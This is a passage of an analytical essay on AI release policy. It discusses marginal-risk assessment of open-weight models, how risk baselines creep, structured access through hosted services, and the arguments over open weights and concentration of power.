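4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" applied a framework for assessing the added risk from open models to seven earlier studies of misuse, and found that six had left out or only partly completed at least one step. Those six studies didn't show by themselves that open weights increased the risk, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

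Kapoor and colleagues then judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had other tools, there was no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open-weight models, and defenders could use the same technology. They judged the marginal risk from sexual images of real people to be considerable. Open-weight models had already made such images much easier to produce, many of these models ran on an ordinary laptop or phone, and there was no good defense.

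The first of these judgments is out of date, now that open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro can exploit real software flaws. Kapoor and colleagues expected marginal risk to change as models and defenses improved. Their reasoning about defenders may still hold, but a developer can't rely on an estimate from 2024.

They also pointed out that their framework can't be used to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the risks against the benefits or cover risks nobody has thought of.

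When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it relied heavily on a comparison with other models available at the time. Wallace and colleagues explain that they gave more weight to the model's added harm than in earlier OpenAI releases because the company would have few ways to intervene afterwards. It makes sense to be more careful about a release that can't be undone, but the comparison is also the part of the assessment most likely to change.

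Judging a release by its marginal risk conflicts with Shevlane and Dafoe's advice to choose a rule for the whole field. They also thought researchers should disregard the argument that a new paper adds little to what is already public. Marginal risk is the right measure for the narrower question of how much difference one release will make.

### How baselines creep

If every developer asks only that narrower question, the total risk can grow a great deal. Suppose that ten releases each raise the risk by 5 percent compared with what was available just before. Together they raise it by

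1.05¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 0.63, or 63 percent.

After 15 such releases, the risk has more than doubled, although no developer added more than 5 percent.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two baselines for measuring the risk a new model adds. A pre-AI baseline compares the model with a world without modern AI, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent about which baseline they used.

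Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much the choice of baseline matters. In Moonshot's test, the model added nothing to what people could already get from DeepSeek, but it was a large increase over Moonshot's previous model.

A strict version of Moonshot's rule would keep released models from gradually becoming more dangerous, because no developer would release a model more dangerous than any already available. The danger would still creep up if developers allowed themselves small increases, or if one developer ignored the rule and the others took its model as their new baseline.

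Some companies' policies explicitly let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper objects that a company can easily misjudge a competitor's model. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, also grow with the number of users, so a second unsafe model makes things worse even if the first is just as bad. And a single careless company could lead many others to lower their standards at the same time.

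*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it inappropriate to compare a new model with every other available model, because some of those already lack adequate safeguards.

Percentages can also hide the size of the harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5 percent increase in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5 percent increase in deaths from shark attacks, so developers should state the increase in absolute terms.

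Other industries often avoid creep by setting a fixed limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of US aviation, where the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing its flight and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour, even if a competitor's planes are less safe.

Nobody can yet calculate such a number for a language model, and marginal risk is usually easier to measure than the total, as *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* acknowledges. A reasonable compromise is to report marginal risk against both a post-AI baseline, which shows what withholding this model would achieve, and a pre-AI baseline, which shows how much the whole field has changed the risk.

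### Letting people use a model without giving them the weights

Structured access means letting people use a model through a controlled service without giving them the files. Shevlane divides the controls into two kinds. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around those limits by changing the model or building a copy.

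OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an online service in 2020. It allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords from a text, and banned others, such as writing spam. It decided case by case about uses in between, such as writing social media posts. The service let OpenAI enforce these rules and change them later, which it could not do with GPT-2 once that model's weights were public.

Anthropic used several levels of access in 2026. Zhang cites its Mythos model as one kept from the public because of cybersecurity concerns. The organizations in Project Glasswing could use Claude Mythos Preview but never had the weights. In June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. The company explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Fable 5's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

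That last measure works only on a hosted model, because anyone with the stronger model's weights could run it for every request. Anthropic can also tighten or loosen its safeguards as it learns more, whereas OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 could only widen access.

Hosting can hinder legitimate users, because the company may refuse their requests or send them to a weaker model. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest checking customers' identities, so that a virologist with a good reason could use model abilities that an anonymous account couldn't. The company could withdraw this access from anyone who abused it.

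These controls aren't perfect. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed model is safe, because people can often get around its safeguards. Competitors can also copy some of its abilities through distillation, as Alibaba and others did with Claude. Hendrycks and colleagues think companies can realistically protect model weights from theft by terrorists and disloyal employees, but not by the most capable governments.

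### The case for open weights

Much of what researchers know about the risks of weights comes from open-weight models. Cooper and colleagues used them to measure how much of *Harry Potter* a model had memorized, and Cammarata studied the neurons of one. Some research on how models work isn't possible through an ordinary online service. Kapoor and colleagues also note that companies regularly retire their closed models. Outside researchers then can't repeat their experiments, which they could do indefinitely if they had the weights.

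Open weights also let outsiders check what a developer says about its model. They can test it without permission, in ways the developer didn't think of or might prefer to avoid. A company that hosts a model can turn away its critics, or change the model while they are studying it.

For defenders, having a model's weights matters as much as how capable the model is. A company investigating a break-in may not want to send its private code and records to another firm, and a hospital may not be allowed to send out patients' data. With the weights, they can run the model on their own computers, adapt it to their systems and keep using it if the internet connection fails. Attackers with enough money or skill will probably find a capable model anyway, so withholding weights may hurt small defenders most.

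Zhang gives reasons to doubt that defenders will benefit more than attackers. An attacker needs only one success, while defenders have to guard against every attack, and they can't fully trust AI tools in important systems while those tools still make mistakes. An early poll of experts suggested that attackers may have the advantage, at least in the short term. But the balance probably varies by model. Defenders gain a lot from a model that finds flaws in software they can patch, and very little from one that makes sexual images.

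Independence from a few large companies may be the strongest argument for releasing weights, since hosted access can't provide it. A business or government that relies on a hosted model depends on the owner's prices, rules and continued goodwill. People with the weights can keep using the model whatever happens to its developer. They can also adapt it to a language the developer has no commercial reason to support, and decide for themselves what the model should and shouldn't say. Kapoor and colleagues consider that last decision too important to leave to one company, given how many people now get information through these models.

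These benefits have limits. Weights alone don't show what data the developer used, and open models don't make the market for processors less concentrated. Kapoor and colleagues expect open models to reduce the danger of everyone depending on the same system, because people can customize them. But Tse and colleagues point out that many applications may still be built on the same few open models and share their flaws. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open models' economic value and relied on figures for open-source software, which one study expects to add about 2.2 percent to countries' GDP in the long run.

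The benefits of releasing weights do not cancel the risk of a particular release, but they also last as long as the file exists. A developer that considers only the permanent harm will withhold too much.

### Whether hosted access concentrates power

Critics of structured access argue that it gives AI companies too much power. In Project Glasswing, for example, Anthropic decided which organizations could search their software with Claude Mythos Preview, and everyone else had to wait. The objection applies even if Anthropic chose well, because nobody outside the company had a vote.

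Shevlane anticipated this objection in 2022 and replied first that companies don't have to make these decisions alone. Governments could set rules for who gets access to what, as they do when they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. Independent organizations could set the standards instead. Governments could also require companies to let outside researchers study their models.

He also questioned whether releasing a model distributes power at all, drawing on the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between a freedom to do something and a power over other people's rights and duties. Downloading a model gives people the freedom to use it as they like, but no say in how others use it. "Democratizing" AI can mean letting many people use it or letting people decide together how it is used. Releasing the weights does the first but makes the second harder, because a collective decision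 can't bind people who already have the file.

Finally, Shevlane argued that wider access may mostly help those who already have power. Making handcuffs widely available helps the police make arrests, but it doesn't give everyone else the power to arrest people. Similarly, an employee can't use AI surveillance software on their boss. A company that hosts its model can refuse to serve a government that wants to use it for repression, but it loses that option if it releases the weights.

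The handcuffs comparison works well for surveillance, which requires authority over other people, but less well for a general model, which a small company can use to repair its software or a student can use to learn.

The argument from Hohfeld also leaves out the immunities in his scheme, which protect a person from having someone else change their legal position. People who download weights get something similar in practice, because the developer can no longer take the model away from them. Supporters of open weights want this independence, which the freedom to use a hosted model doesn't include.

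Shevlane's reply is therefore strongest where outside rules already exist, and he accepts that without them the developer keeps the power. He suggests a central repository that would host models from many developers, with experts deciding who could use which abilities. This would help university laboratories that can't afford to run such a service, and it would take decisions about access away from the companies that profit from them, though users would still depend on whoever ran the repository.
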